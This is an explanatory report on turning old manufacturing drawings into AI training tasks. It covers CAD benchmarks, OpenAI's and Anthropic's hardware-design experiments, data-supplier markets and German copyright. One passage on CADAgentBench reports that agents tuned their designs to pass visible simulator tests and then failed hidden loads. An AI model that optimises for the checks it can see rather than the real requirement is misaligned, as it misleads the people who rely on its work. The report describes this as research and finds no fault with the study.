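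Existing tests cover parts of this problem. *MUSE* (2026) tests the design of products with several components. Its grader looks up the precision of the manufacturing process and judges whether the visible gaps are plausible. This check would catch parts that have fused together but is unlikely to catch a difference of 0.05 mm. *Done Is Not Correct* uses tolerance bands to specify how far a model's part may deviate from the instructions, but it doesn't test whether the model can choose tolerances itself, and it includes no assemblies.

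The original ±0.1 mm may not have been a mistake. If each dimension is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, about one set in 24 won't fit. If the workshop's parts cluster around the nominal size, with a standard deviation of a third of the tolerance, about one in 740 won't. A firm that assembled by hand could have swapped a plate in those rare cases and saved money on all the others. A grader that requires every set to fit even in the worst case would mark this sensible decision as an error, and the drawing doesn't show which rule the designer was using.

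### What the archive leaves out

A drawing often omits the reasons for a decision, the alternatives that failed, and what the workshop did with the design. This is the main weakness in the founders' premise that old drawings contain engineering knowledge. A machinist may have known to take a little off an edge that always caught, or to let the machine warm up before cutting the slot. If workers routinely corrected for a poor drawing, the product was good but the drawing was still wrong, and a model trained on the drawing would learn the mistake.

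Even the decisions can be hard to read. Many dimensions have no tolerance of their own and rely on a general standard cited in a note in the corner of the sheet. *LABIT* (2026), a test for assembly robots, uses three classes from the standard DIN ISO 2768-1: ±0.2 mm for medium, ±0.5 mm for coarse and ±1 mm for very coarse. At ±0.2 mm on all four dimensions, the gap in the slot would range from −0.6 to 1.0 mm, and someone who missed the note would not know this. Older sheets cite standards that have since been replaced and use old material names, such as St 37 for the steel now called S235. CAD files from discontinued programs may need conversion, which can lose the steps that built the part.

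Public training data offers little practice with such material. Kou and colleagues drew on textbooks, handbooks and design platforms, and they state that old blueprints and company-specific practices are outside their scope. A German archive could fill this gap if somebody who understands the old conventions prepares the tasks.

The founders have a reasonable reply to the complaint about missing reasons, because an archive may hold more than single drawings. A drawing's revision table sometimes explains a change in a short note, such as "hole enlarged, pin jammed". Without such a note, the model's task can still be to meet a requirement that the new version satisfies and the old one doesn't, if an engineer can establish what that requirement was.

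Inspection records would help with tolerances. Suppose the plates in the three-plate assembly averaged 9.98 mm and all measured within 0.03 mm of that. Even three plates of 10.01 mm would leave 0.07 mm of clearance in the narrowest permitted slot. The factory would then have had no reason to tighten its tolerances, and a good answer would leave them unchanged. Records of rejected parts and customer complaints would show where the designers had been too optimistic.

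A finished set contains the assembly drawing, the drawings of all its parts and the parts list. A task author can use it to calculate whether everything fits, but it doesn't show how much hand-fitting the product took. The workshop's lists of operations could supply a manufacturing plan and, if they include times, some idea of cost.

These records are useful only if somebody can connect them. *AI in New Product Development* (Molitor, Larichev and colleagues, 2025), a white paper by the consultancy Accenture and two German research institutes, describes engineering data as typically scattered across systems, ambiguous, incomplete and weakly linked. The paper is mainly about companies that develop complex modern products. A small family firm may have fewer systems to search, but it may also have thrown out its inspection sheets. If it kept them but filed them by customer and date, and the drawings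 by part number, an engineer would have to match the two by hand before anyone could write the first task.

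## OpenAI's test device and the limits of AI in engineering

OpenAI, the kind of lab General Data wants to sell to, has published some of the best recent evidence on where AI models fall short in engineering. *Accelerating engineering for the physical world* (3 November 2026) covers mechanical and electrical design and states that the lab is "teaching models to support that work". OpenAI therefore has a use for engineering tasks, whether or not it buys any from outside.

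### A device designed in under a week

As a side project, two OpenAI employees designed a small device for talking to Codex, the lab's coding agent. They used GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. 凤凰网's *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra从头设计硬件* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that OpenAI wanted to see whether Astra could produce a device without anyone editing the design directly. The employees could presumably still guide the model by giving instructions and rejecting drafts.

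The model first worked out what the device needed to do. For the appearance, it drew on toys, games and OpenAI's recent work with the keyboard maker Work Louder. That work produced the Codex Micro, a $230 keypad for programmers, which DesignWanted's *How does a digital company do industrial design?* describes as OpenAI's first branded hardware. Astra then designed the enclosure and the structure that holds the components inside it, chose the components, and laid out the circuit board to fit the space. It also designed the user interface and wrote the firmware, the software that runs on the device.

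These jobs depend on one another. If a connector moves by 2 mm on the board, the opening in the enclosure has to move with it. The firmware also has to match the chosen chip. Astra finished the design in under a week. A contract manufacturer, a factory that builds other companies' products, then made a small batch of prototypes in under a month.

The device needed several more rounds of review and changes before it was ready for production. Astra had not consistently allowed for tolerances, assembly details, or the manufacturer's production limits. OpenAI treats these as areas where its future models should improve.

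Such faults are easy to miss in a prototype. A moulded plastic case needs draft angles, slight tapers that let it slide out of the mould, but a 3D-printed prototype doesn't. A technician building ten prototypes can also file an opening wider or work around a screw that a screwdriver can't reach, whereas a production run of ten thousand needs a design that goes together every time.

The result supports the founders' view that models lack manufacturing knowledge, and it is more convincing because OpenAI had no commercial reason to exaggerate its model's faults. However, new products usually go through several prototypes even when experienced engineers design them. Without a human team's work on the same device for comparison, it's hard to tell how many of the extra rounds the model caused.

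The word "consistently" also implies that Astra allowed for these things some of the time, so it may have known the relevant rules and failed to apply them. More practice with a strict grader could fix that without a new source of knowledge.

An old archive also probably wouldn't contain what was missing. Production limits vary by factory. The narrowest copper track a factory can make on a circuit board depends on its equipment, and factories commonly give customers a list of such limits. A nail maker's drawings from 1960 can't supply them. Textbooks explain how to calculate tolerances, and a lab can generate as many exercises like the three plates in a slot as it wants. An archive is most likely to help with assembly details, because workers often discover them on the line, but only if someone wrote the problem down.

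OpenAI still hires people for this kind of work. In September 2026, it had an advertisement online for a mechanical engineer to design motors. The company wanted someone proficient in manufacturing drawings and tolerance analysis, and interested in using AI for repetitive work, "with careful engineering review".

### From BenchCAD to BenchCAD 2.0

OpenAI's announcement also reported a much higher score for a newer model on BenchCAD 2.0, a benchmark for AI models that design with code. Designing with code is a quite recent approach for AI. Stevenson (2026) explains in *AI CAD Models Approach 100% Accuracy on BenchCAD Benchmark* that earlier AI tools for 3D modelling mostly produced a surface that looked right but had the wrong dimensions. Newer tools generate the steps that build the part in a CAD program.

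The original BenchCAD came out in May 2026. *BenchCAD* (2026), a post by one of its developers, describes a collection of more than 17,000 programs, each of which builds a mechanical part, such as a gear, a spring or a bracket, from one of 106 families. Four tasks test whether a model can understand, write and edit such programs. According to BenchCAD, the research group that maintains the test, the scoring divides the parts into small cubes and uses intersection over union (IoU), so small features count for little.

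General models did badly at first. In BenchCAD's results from May, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an overall score of 0.397 and an average IoU of 0.279. Models tended to get a part's outline right but miss the threads, rounded edges and draft angles, and they were weakest at editing.

A model with only 2 billion parameters did much better after training on BenchCAD's programs. On kinds of parts outside its training data, it reached an IoU of 0.563 after supervised learning and 0.714 after reinforcement learning. Much of the early weakness therefore came from too little training on such programs, and a public collection of them was enough to correct it.

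By September, the top score left little room for improvement on the test. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 95.9% for the model, compared with 83.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.3%, but on a version of the test with three modifications. Each score is the model's best at any level of reasoning effort. The programs are also free to download, so newer models may have been trained on some of them. The test's developers plan a harder edition with private cases.

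BenchCAD 2.0 followed on 12 October, according to the references of *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (2026), a paper on a separate CAD benchmark. BenchCAD's developers had planned the new version as a test of agents, which can use tools, run their own programs, look at the result and try again. The model must rebuild 3D parts and whole assemblies, and work out the connections on circuit boards. Astra scored 0.594 at its highest reasoning setting. A newer internal model, about which OpenAI disclosed nothing else, averaged 0.875.

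Anthropic's next model made a similar jump on version 2.1. Stevenson (2026) reports in *BenchCAD’s Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future* that this version's core test has 100 cases in six tasks, some of which start from engineering drawings. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 0.835 in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for agents, and 0.754 in the benchmark's standard set-up.

| Test | Model | Score |
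|---|---|---|
| BenchCAD, May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.397 |
| BenchCAD, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.9% |
| BenchCAD 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.594 |
| BenchCAD 2.0 | OpenAI's internal model | 0.875 |
| BenchCAD 2.1, in Claude Code | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.444 |
| BenchCAD 2.1, in Claude Code | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.835 |
| BenchCAD 2.1, standard set-up | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.754 |

The table shows that both labs improved quickly, but not whether OpenAI's internal model is better than Fable 5.2, because scores from different versions or set-ups are not comparable. The internal model's shortfall was about 69% smaller than Astra's. Fable's rise of 0.39 is too large to be luck, because the standard error of an average over 100 cases scored between 0 and 1 is at most 0.05.

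The cause of the jumps is much less clear. Stevenson credits Fable 5.2's result to better geometric reasoning and to the model's ability to inspect its work, discard a failing layout and start again. Fable 5.1 also ran in Claude Code, so access to the tools can't fully explain the difference. OpenAI's internal model could have learned from licensed drawings, computer-generated parts, corrections by the lab's own engineers, or none of these. OpenAI published its score only 22 days after the benchmark came out, which left little time to prepare material for it. The improvement is at least as consistent with better general training as with a new supply of engineering records.

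A score of 0.875 is also an average. If cases can earn partial credit, seven in eight could be perfect, or almost all could contain a small mistake. A workshop could use most of the parts in the first situation but very few in the second.

More importantly, the benchmark mostly tests reconstruction. When a model rebuilds a part from a drawing, an engineer has already decided the wall thickness, the fits and the order of assembly. Astra had to make those decisions itself for the test device, and it had trouble with them. The newer model might do better at this too, because keeping track of how the parts of an assembly fit together is useful for both tasks. The device test can't show whether it would, because the test used Astra, which was already well behind the newer model on the benchmark.

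Anthropic has tried something similar to OpenAI's device. Fable 5.2 worked with Diode Computers to design a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet. According to Stevenson, the model chose components, routed the boards, wrote firmware and kept track of clearances, antenna placement and the fit between board and case. The enclosures were designed for 3D printing, which avoids many of the limits of moulding.

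### Whether the parts work

Astra's launch demonstrations included a car transmission that the model had built in the CAD program FreeCAD (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). A picture of a gearbox doesn't show whether the gears mesh, however impressive it looks. Several research groups have built tests to check for flaws of this kind.

*CAD-bench*, which is unrelated to BenchCAD, has 17 tasks that range from basic solids to threaded parts that must screw together and gear trains that must turn. *CADEngBench* (2026) adds simulation and checks whether a part still behaves correctly when one of its dimensions changes and whether it joins correctly to other parts. In August, before Astra's release, models struggled with functional edits and precise assembly.

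The most recent results come from *CADAgentBench* (Wu, 2026), dated 3 December. The benchmark has 200 public tasks drawn from real industrial parts and published standards. Its developers altered the dimensions so that a model could not just reproduce a memorized standard part, and confirmed that the tasks were solvable. Agents reconstruct a part in one track and design a load-bearing structure in the other. The best of 11 leading agents scored 75.0% overall, and models from different families led the two tracks.

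The agents failed in different ways on the two tracks. They still had trouble reading dense drawings even when they could view their own parts in three dimensions. This finding is the most encouraging one for the founders, since factory drawings are often dense. But a lab could also get dense drawings from a current manufacturer or write a program to generate them.

On the design track, agents could test their structures in a simulator as they worked. They tuned their designs to pass those tests, then failed the final grader, which applied loads they hadn't seen. A bracket that holds 500 newtons from above may bend when the same force comes from the side, and an agent that tests only the load from above will remove the material needed to resist the load from the side. OpenAI's device may have had a similar problem. Astra could check whether a board fitted its enclosure far more easily than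 whether a worker could assemble the two.

A lab can address this by varying the loads during training and keeping some of them hidden. This requires a simulator but not an archive. Old records would help the lab choose the loads, because a firm that has had brackets returned for sixty years knows which ones break and how, while an engineer writing a test from scratch has to guess.

Planning how to make a part is harder to test, and there is little public evidence. Andy's *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts* describes an engineer's weekend experiment from June 2026, in which models working from engineering drawings sometimes produced a workable plan for a simple part. The experiment was small and predates Astra, so it is weak evidence of what the best models can do now.

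### Learning from working engineers

OpenAI also has access to engineering knowledge through companies that use its models. IT之家's *OpenAI展示员工“副业”硬件成果* (2026), another Chinese report on the November announcement, describes OpenAI's research collaboration with aerodynamics and crash-safety engineers at the carmaker Mazda. The engineers use simulations of airflow and of the car's structure to explore new designs, aiming for a better balance between styling, performance and cost.

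This kind of collaboration has two advantages over an archive. An engineer who rejects a design can explain why, whereas the person who changed a dimension in 1962 usually can't. Simulations can also score thousands of variants that nobody ever drew, including bad ones. But airflow and crash simulations don't show whether a worker can reach a bolt. OpenAI's right to train on Mazda's data would also depend on their contract.

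OpenAI's work on chips, including a collaboration with AMD that it described on 18 November, has a further advantage because chip factories give designers their production limits as rules, which software can use to check a model's layout immediately. Mechanical workshops rarely have such complete rules. The people who run the machines know many of the limits but haven't written them down, and turning that knowledge into rules might be worth more to a lab than another thousand drawings.

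OpenAI's own hardware staff are another source of corrections. 凤凰网 reports that they use Codex and ChatGPT to edit CAD models, prepare manufacturing drawings, set up simulations and review designs. Their use of the models, measured in tokens, has grown 23-fold since February 2026. Token counts measure activity rather than quality, since an agent that makes many failed attempts uses more tokens than one that succeeds immediately.

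OpenAI's collaboration with the racing team Chip Ganassi Racing is the closest to General Data's business. IT之家 reports that OpenAI is testing whether its models can turn 3D scans of parts into editable CAD files and manufacturing drawings when the originals are missing. If this works well, a lab could recover the shapes of surviving old parts without finding an archive.

A scan records only the size of one part, however, possibly after years of wear. A shaft that measures 24.985 mm would satisfy the 25 g6 tolerance, but it would also satisfy a tolerance three times as wide. The scan can't show which tolerance the designer specified, but the original drawing can.

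## Rival suppliers and the labs' own teams

If old drawings contain decisions that a lab can't recover from a scan, other companies can look for those drawings too. Several already pay firms for their internal records, though most want office records, such as emails and project files. Of these companies, micro1 has the largest published budget.

### micro1's billion dollars

micro1 began in 2022 as a hiring business with an AI interviewer and a marketplace for technical workers. It moved into training data in early 2025, according to Shao (2026), in *Little-known AI startup Micro1 tries to trump Google's bid*, and by August 2026 it was taking in money at a gross rate of $500 million a year. On 9 October it announced that it would spend $1 billion over twelve months on buying and licensing company records. The bank Citi and Hercules Capital, which lends to young technology companies, are providing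 the money. If this is a loan, as seems likely, micro1 will have to repay it even if the labs lose interest.

micro1 wants operating procedures, internal documents, customer records, project histories and records of how teams make decisions. It uses them to build environments in which a model can practise the same work. Constantin reports that sellers keep ownership of their data and can review samples before micro1 uses it. The company may rewrite some records to make them harder to trace to the original.

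Payments to sellers have changed quickly. An earlier version of micro1's *Monetize your company's operational data* listed payments of more than $100,000 for an ordinary partnership, more than $500,000 for a large one and more than $1 million for "highly unique" material. By December micro1 had raised the top level to more than $3 million.

micro1 may need to pay such prices to spend the $1 billion. In a September court filing, it reported more than 50 data deals in 45 days, without naming the sellers or the sums. At that pace it would sign about 400 deals in a year, and would have to pay an average of about $2.5 million for each to spend the full amount. Few small firms are likely to have records worth that much, so micro1 probably needs some very large sellers or many more small ones.

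Few German family manufacturers currently qualify to sell to micro1. The company asks for at least 30 full-time employees and records mainly in English, and it gives priority to American firms, then other Western ones. A separate call for sellers, micro1's *Enterprise Data Partnership*, also sets a maximum of 200 employees and requires "active use of modern software tools". It lists recruiters, consultancies, law firms and logistics companies among its examples of suitable businesses, but no manufacturers.

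| micro1's condition | German firms it leaves out | What micro1 would need to drop it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 employees | Small workshops | A change of policy |
| At most 200 employees (one call only) | Larger family firms | A change of policy |
| Records mainly in English | Most family manufacturers | German-speaking staff and some translation |
| Modern software in use | Firms that still work mostly on paper | Scanning, and engineers who can read old drawings |
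| American firms first | All of them, while enough Americans sell | A lab that asks for German material |

The lower size limit already seems flexible. In June, micro1 approached Robby Hogle, the owner of a 14-employee heating and ventilation firm in Michigan, according to The Information's *Why Data Labeling Startups Are Paying HVAC Companies $150,000 For Data*. Hogle tests how well different models process invoices and payroll. This is paid evaluation work and involves no archive, but it shows micro1 will deal with a very small firm that has something it wants.

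The language condition wouldn't protect General Data for long either. A drawing contains few words, many of them standard notes, and micro1 could have German speakers phoning manufacturers within weeks. But micro1 kept its preference for English when it tripled its top price between October and December, which suggests its customers mostly want the records of English-speaking offices.

Old paper records are a better barrier to rivals, because somebody has to know which sheets are worth scanning and what the tolerances on them were for. micro1 would need mechanical engineers for this, but it started out recruiting technical workers and should be able to find some, so General Data's lead may last only months.

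### What other companies pay for archives

OOAK, a start-up in Paris, is closer to General Data in its methods. Shao (2026), in *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue*, describes how the company licenses emails, chats and project files from firms with 50 to 500 employees and turns them into environments for American AI labs. It pays $50,000 to $1 million per deal and has signed about 70 organisations, including law firms, finance firms and scientific laboratories. Its staff grew from three in June to about 30 by December. Its chief executive, Pierre-Louis Vouteau, says annualized revenue exceeds $100 million, a rate based on two months of revenue. If he is right, a small European team with $3.7 million from investors can build a large business in this trade within months.

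Much of OOAK's work comes after the contract is signed. Its software gives each person the same substitute name in every email, ticket and file, so that a model can still follow a decision from one record to the next. Staff then look for personal details that the software missed, and the firm that supplied the records must approve the result. An archive of drawings needs less of this work, because most of the personal information is in one corner of each sheet. Linking the old version of a part to the new one is harder than removing that information.

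OOAK also has to guess what the labs want. Labs explain little because a request for specific data could reveal to competitors where a lab's model is weak. OOAK has recently started training small models on records to see whether the models' scores improve before it recommends the records to a lab. General Data could do the same with a batch of drawings, and a good result would be more persuasive than the archive's age.

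Most of the other deals involve software companies, often ones that have closed. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) summarises an investigation into SimpleClosure, a company that helps failed start-ups wind down. SimpleClosure began offering data sales in April 2026 and had handled more than 150 by October. Keelan Miskell, who had closed a cryptocurrency start-up, received about $25,000 for its code and expected about $15,000 more for its files and messages.

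Firms with more to sell get larger offers, but some turn them down. Mercor, one of the biggest suppliers of training data, offered the software company Warmly up to $300,000 for its chats, code records, files and meeting transcripts. The offer came eight days after Warmly announced its sale to a larger company, according to 科创板日报's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a Chinese news report. Warmly's founder turned down Mercor and several others.

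| Seller | Material | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miskell's start-up | Code | About $25,000 | Paid |
| Miskell's start-up | Files and messages | About $15,000 | Expected |
| Warmly | Chats, code records, files, transcripts | Up to $300,000 | Refused |
| Firms that license to OOAK | Emails, chats, project files | $50,000 to $1 million | OOAK's stated range |
| Firms that license to micro1 | Operational records | $100,000 to over $3 million | Advertised |
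| Spirit Airlines | Emails, messages, employee records | $10 million | Approved by a court |

The advertised amounts are less reliable than those from completed sales. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) summarises sales pitches in which brokers quoted one-off fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million and claimed that labs spend more than $45 billion on private data. The spending figure is over six times willdepue's estimate of what all outside suppliers take in. A nail maker who receives such an email should not treat the fee as a firm offer.

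The roughly 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages in the Spirit sale sold for an average of less than two cents each. At that rate, an archive of 10,000 drawings would bring in about $170. A drawing contains more work than an email, but the buyer is paying for what it can build from the records, and quantity alone adds little. Nick Heiner, who leads environment building at the data supplier Surge AI, makes a similar point about variety, saying that one company's chat history can be worth more than another's chats, emails and calendars together.

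Nobody has shown publicly how much this material improves a model. MIT Technology Review noted that no company had released a test comparing training on real company data with the alternatives. The labs may have run such tests privately. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that model developers in China now compare training runs with and without a purchased dataset, and have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be messy.

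General Data also has a competitor that doesn't need an archive. In *ai cad training data services*, CAD/CAM Services offers AI companies datasets made by its own CAD staff for fields such as cars, industrial equipment, and tool and die making. The firm has converted and modelled parts for customers since 1988, so it already has the engineers that General Data would have to hire. The offer is an advertisement and doesn't prove that any lab has bought the datasets. But a lab that only wants correct parts with clean drawings can order new ones and avoid the question of who owns archived designs.

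### What a task is worth to a lab

A lab should be willing to pay more for a task if it is going to spend a lot of computing on it. Mechanize, which sells training tasks, put numbers on this in August 2025. It expected an attempt at a difficult task to take about 500,000 tokens within a year. At $15 per million tokens, the price xAI then charged for its model Grok 4, one attempt costs $7.50. With 64 attempts per training run and five runs, the total is:

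$7.50 × 64 × 5 = $2,400 per task

Mechanize concludes that spending $100 on the task itself would make little sense. Token prices stand in for the cost of computing because the lab could have sold that computing to customers instead.

The result depends heavily on the first two numbers. A lab's price to customers includes a profit margin, and a lab with spare computers gives up less than the full price by using them for training. Many tasks also take far fewer than 500,000 tokens. In 2025, Mechanize put the figure at about 100,000 in its own experience. But it also cited an Epoch AI finding that the length of attempts was growing fivefold a year, and another year at that rate would turn 500,000 tokens into 2.5 million.

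| Tokens per attempt | Cost per million tokens | Computing per task |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $5 | $160 |
| 100,000 | $15 | $480 |
| 500,000 | $5 | $800 |
| 500,000 | $15 | $2,400 |
| 2,500,000 | $15 | $12,000 |

The last row assumes that token prices stay at their 2025 level. If they fell as fast as attempts grew, the cost per task would stay at $2,400. Mechanical design could fall anywhere in this range. An agent that rebuilds one bracket may finish quickly, while one that designs an assembly, runs simulations and inspects pictures of the result will use far more tokens.

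The amount a lab spends on computing per task affects which seller is cheaper. Suppose a lab can buy carelessly made tasks for $100 each, half of which turn out to be useless, or carefully made ones for $1,000 each that all work. If the lab spends $2,400 on computing for every task, including the useless ones, a working task costs it $5,000 from the careless seller and $3,400 from the careful one. If it spends only $160 on computing per task, the careless seller is cheaper, at $520 per working task against $1,160. The two sellers cost the lab the same when computing is $800 per task.

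The example's assumption that half the tasks are useless is plausible. 硅星人Pro reports that OpenAI stopped using a well-known test of software repairs after finding serious problems in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it had checked, and tasks based on old drawings have more ways to go wrong. A lab can reduce the waste by checking each task after the first run, when it has spent $480 instead of $2,400. That makes carelessly made tasks less expensive than the example implies and weakens Mechanize's argument somewhat.

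The calculation also does not measure what the model learns. A lab could spend $2,400 on computing for a nail-making task and get no improvement in anything it cares about. The cost of computing is a reason to avoid bad tasks, but the value of a good task depends on whether customers will pay for a model that is better at mechanical design.

Market prices are at least compatible with the lower part of Mechanize's range. 硅星人Pro reports that Chinese developers pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one recording of a user's actions, and up to about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a complete record of a piece of work. These amounts are close to the $200 to $2,000 per task from Barber and Denain's interviews, although the recordings are not training tasks with graders.

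### One buyer or several

Suppose General Data makes 500 tasks from its archives and sells them at $1,000 each. A non-exclusive buyer pays $500,000. If exclusivity costs four to five times as much, as two founders told Barber and Denain, an exclusive buyer pays $2 million to $2.5 million. Three non-exclusive buyers pay $1.5 million in total. General Data would need at least five of them to earn more than the lower exclusive price, and at least six to earn more than the higher one.

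Finding that many buyers is hard. Mercor's best-known customers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. If General Data approached these five and Meta, and each had an even chance of buying, it could expect three sales. Open sale would beat an exclusive price of $2 million only if each lab's chance of buying were above two in three.

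The labs' models also differ in ability, so the same set of tasks won't suit all of them at the same time. A start-up that sells exclusively to one lab doesn't have to wait for the weaker models to catch up. It also gets the money at once, which matters when it has already paid for scanning and engineers.

Chinese labs could add to the number of buyers. The six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes report cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, though this covers much more than training tasks. But micro1 promises its suppliers that only buyers in the United States and allied countries will get their data. A German machine builder with Chinese competitors would probably want the same promise, which would limit General Data to the few Western labs.

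Exclusive access to the 500 tasks is worth little if a rival can license the same drawings. A careful lab would ask to see General Data's contract with the manufacturer before paying five times the price. General Data would then have to pay the manufacturer for exclusivity as well.

### Labs that do the work themselves

Sceptics doubt that AI labs will rely on outside suppliers for long. Labs can build their own tasks, as Meta's engineers do, and in 2026 they also began trying to buy archives directly. In November a bankruptcy judge let Google buy the records of Spirit Airlines, which had shut down in May, to train AI. Google bid $10 million and won against two middlemen, Mercor, which bid $7.5 million, and micro1, which offered more than Google at $12.5 million. SpaceX's AI unit has also considered buying data from struggling start-ups, according to a Bloomberg report cited by MIT Technology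 Review.

Security is another reason for the labs to keep the work in-house. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after an attack in March. 硅星人Pro reported that four terabytes of data leaked in the attack.

Suppliers are vulnerable because they have few customers. About 91% of Mercor's $614 million in revenue in the first half of 2026 came from developers of large models, and its investors worry about what would happen if those developers bought less. Mercor expects those developers' share of revenue to fall below a third by 2030 as it sells to other businesses. It has also bought Deeptune, which builds training environments for AI agents (Riley, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, July 2026).

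So far, though, the labs have kept buying from outside suppliers even with in-house teams. Mercor's revenue in that half-year was 70% higher than a year earlier and exceeded its total for 2025. A lab would also make only a modest saving by replacing Mercor. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to the experts who do the work, so a lab that hired the same experts at the same rates would save at most a third of what it pays Mercor, and would have to recruit and manage them itself.

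A more serious threat to demand is that models may learn to transfer skills from one job to another. If practice on a few hundred assemblies taught a model to allow for tolerances in any trade, labs would not need drawings from fifty trades. Vouteau replies that the number of buyers will grow because more companies will want to train their own models as training gets easier. That may happen, but those companies will have smaller budgets, and a seller of data has an interest in predicting more buyers.

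The suppliers' best argument against the labs' own teams is that they have access to company archives. A lab's staff can write excellent tasks about gearboxes, but they need a nail maker's permission to use its files. Google's purchase of Spirit Airlines' data shows that a lab can get permission when the archive is big enough, but also that the process can be difficult. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the flight attendants' union and criticism from 121 federal lawmakers. Google had to give up medical, disciplinary and safety records and accept an independent check of the rest.

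A nail maker's drawings would cause much less dispute, but the search and negotiation take nearly as long for 500 useful sheets as for 50,000. For a lab that spends $1 billion a year on training data, a $500,000 purchase is 0.05% of the budget, and few managers would want to negotiate it with a family in the Sauerland by phone at night. Most would rather buy from one supplier that already had contracts with fifty such families.

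That argument applies equally to micro1, OOAK and General Data, and it shows only that labs need someone to collect the drawings. A lab could license the scans and have its own engineers write tasks to suit its latest model. General Data would then earn a broker's fee for making the phone calls, while the lab did the work that adds most of the value.

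## What a manufacturer may license, and what it risks

Before handing over drawings to anyone, a manufacturer has to work out which ones it may share. In late 2025 MECASYS, a Slovak machining firm, published a data sheet that offered AI developers its production records and grouped them by how far it was willing to share them. The firm has no known link to General Data, but a German family manufacturer would have to sort its files in much the same way.

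### A Slovak machine shop's offer

*Mecasys s.r.o*, a company profile on the networking site b2match, describes a small or medium-sized business in Oravská Polhora with 19 years of experience in precision machining. Its fields include aerospace, space and defence. The data sheet contains no prices because the firm wanted partners for an EU grant application: AI developers, other manufacturers, legal experts, and an intermediary to control access to the data.

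MECASYS offered its own drawings of about 7,000 parts, all made since 2015. It also offered about 20,000 3D models of parts, each paired with the program used to machine it. Other records covered operations and times for about 12,000 parts, inspection results and scrapped parts. The firm says these records are linked, so an engineer would not have to match them by hand, as with an old paper archive. A task author could see what the designer wanted, how the workshop cut the part and whether it passed inspection.

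| Tier | Material | How MECASYS would share it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Its own drawings, machining programs | Shareable |
| B | Business records | With pseudonyms, and without customers, prices or margins |
| C | Material under confidentiality agreements | Derivatives only |
| D | Customer identities, prices, margins, other firms' drawings without explicit consent | Excluded |

The derivatives in tier C are features, such as the number of holes in a part, and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from a drawing. A detailed enough set of features can identify a part even without the drawing. A customer's confidentiality agreement may also forbid any use beyond the order itself, in which case the firm would need consent for derivatives too.

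Tier A includes machining programs, which record the path of the cutting tool. Software can work out the shape of the finished part from that path, so sharing the program for a customer's part reveals much of what the customer's drawing would have shown. MECASYS would have to leave those programs out, but the data sheet doesn't explain how it would separate them.

Developers could use the material in two ways. With read-only access, they could view selected, anonymised records. With compute-only access, they could train models on a secure system, or in stages at each data holder, without removing any raw files.

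The grant came from a programme run by HaDEA, an EU agency. The programme's purpose, according to HaDEA's *Data Space for Manufacturing* (2025), was to give authorised AI developers direct or indirect access to manufacturing data. Ideal-ist's *Data Space for Manufacturing*, a guide to the call, lists funding of about €3 million each for up to three projects and requires that data holders keep control of their data. Of the ten applications, four were ineligible and five scored above the threshold. Those five requested a total of €14.9 million from a budget of €9 million. The published results don't name the applicants, so it isn't known whether MECASYS took part.

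### A clip for a carmaker

Old archives are rarely sorted into tiers. Suppose a German firm finds a 1974 drawing of a steel clip it made for a carmaker. An employee drew it, a supervisor signed it, and the carmaker's part number is in the corner.

The firm owns the paper drawing, but that alone doesn't give it the right to license the design. The carmaker may have supplied the whole design, and the firm's draughtsman only copied it into the workshop's format. Or the carmaker may have asked for a clip to hold a certain panel, and the firm worked out the rest. In the second case the rights depend on the contract, and a purchase order from 1974 may be lost. The part number identifies the customer but not who designed the clip.

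The firm may also have promised to keep the drawing confidential. Many German drawings have a printed note that forbids copying them or showing them to others without permission. Some supply contracts contain a similar duty with no end date, and a merger doesn't normally cancel it. The firm would have to ask the carmaker's legal successor for permission. Because nobody has fitted the clip to a car since 1985, the successor may well agree, or may never answer. If it doesn't answer, the firm still lacks permission, so the cautious choice is to put the sheet in the equivalent of tier D.

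### Copyright in the drawing

Section 2 of Germany's *Act on Copyright and Related Rights* (1965; Federal Ministry of Justice's official English translation) protects drawings, plans and sketches of a technical nature, but only if they are the author's own intellectual creation. German courts apply this test to the way a drawing presents its subject. Copyright doesn't protect the technical idea, so a competitor who reads the clip's dimensions and draws a new sheet doesn't infringe. Any patent on the clip expired decades ago.

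A routine workshop drawing may have no copyright, because standards prescribe its views, lines and symbols and leave the draughtsman few creative choices. But it's hard to be sure about a particular drawing without a court ruling, so a careful buyer will want the rights anyway.

If the clip drawing qualifies for copyright, the author is the employee who drew it (section 7). An author can't sell the copyright, only grant rights to use the work (sections 29 and 31). Under section 43, the same rules apply to employees unless the terms or nature of the job provide otherwise, and in practice the employer gets the rights it needs for its business. Where nobody listed the permitted uses, section 31(5) limits them to the purpose both sides had in mind, which in 1974 was making clips.

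Until the end of 2007, German law also made a grant void for any type of use that was still unknown. A transitional rule, section 137l, later extended many old grants to new uses unless the author objected. It applied only where the author had granted all the essential rights exclusively and without limits of time or place. A lawyer would need to assess whether an employee's unwritten grant meets that condition and whether AI training is a separate type of use.

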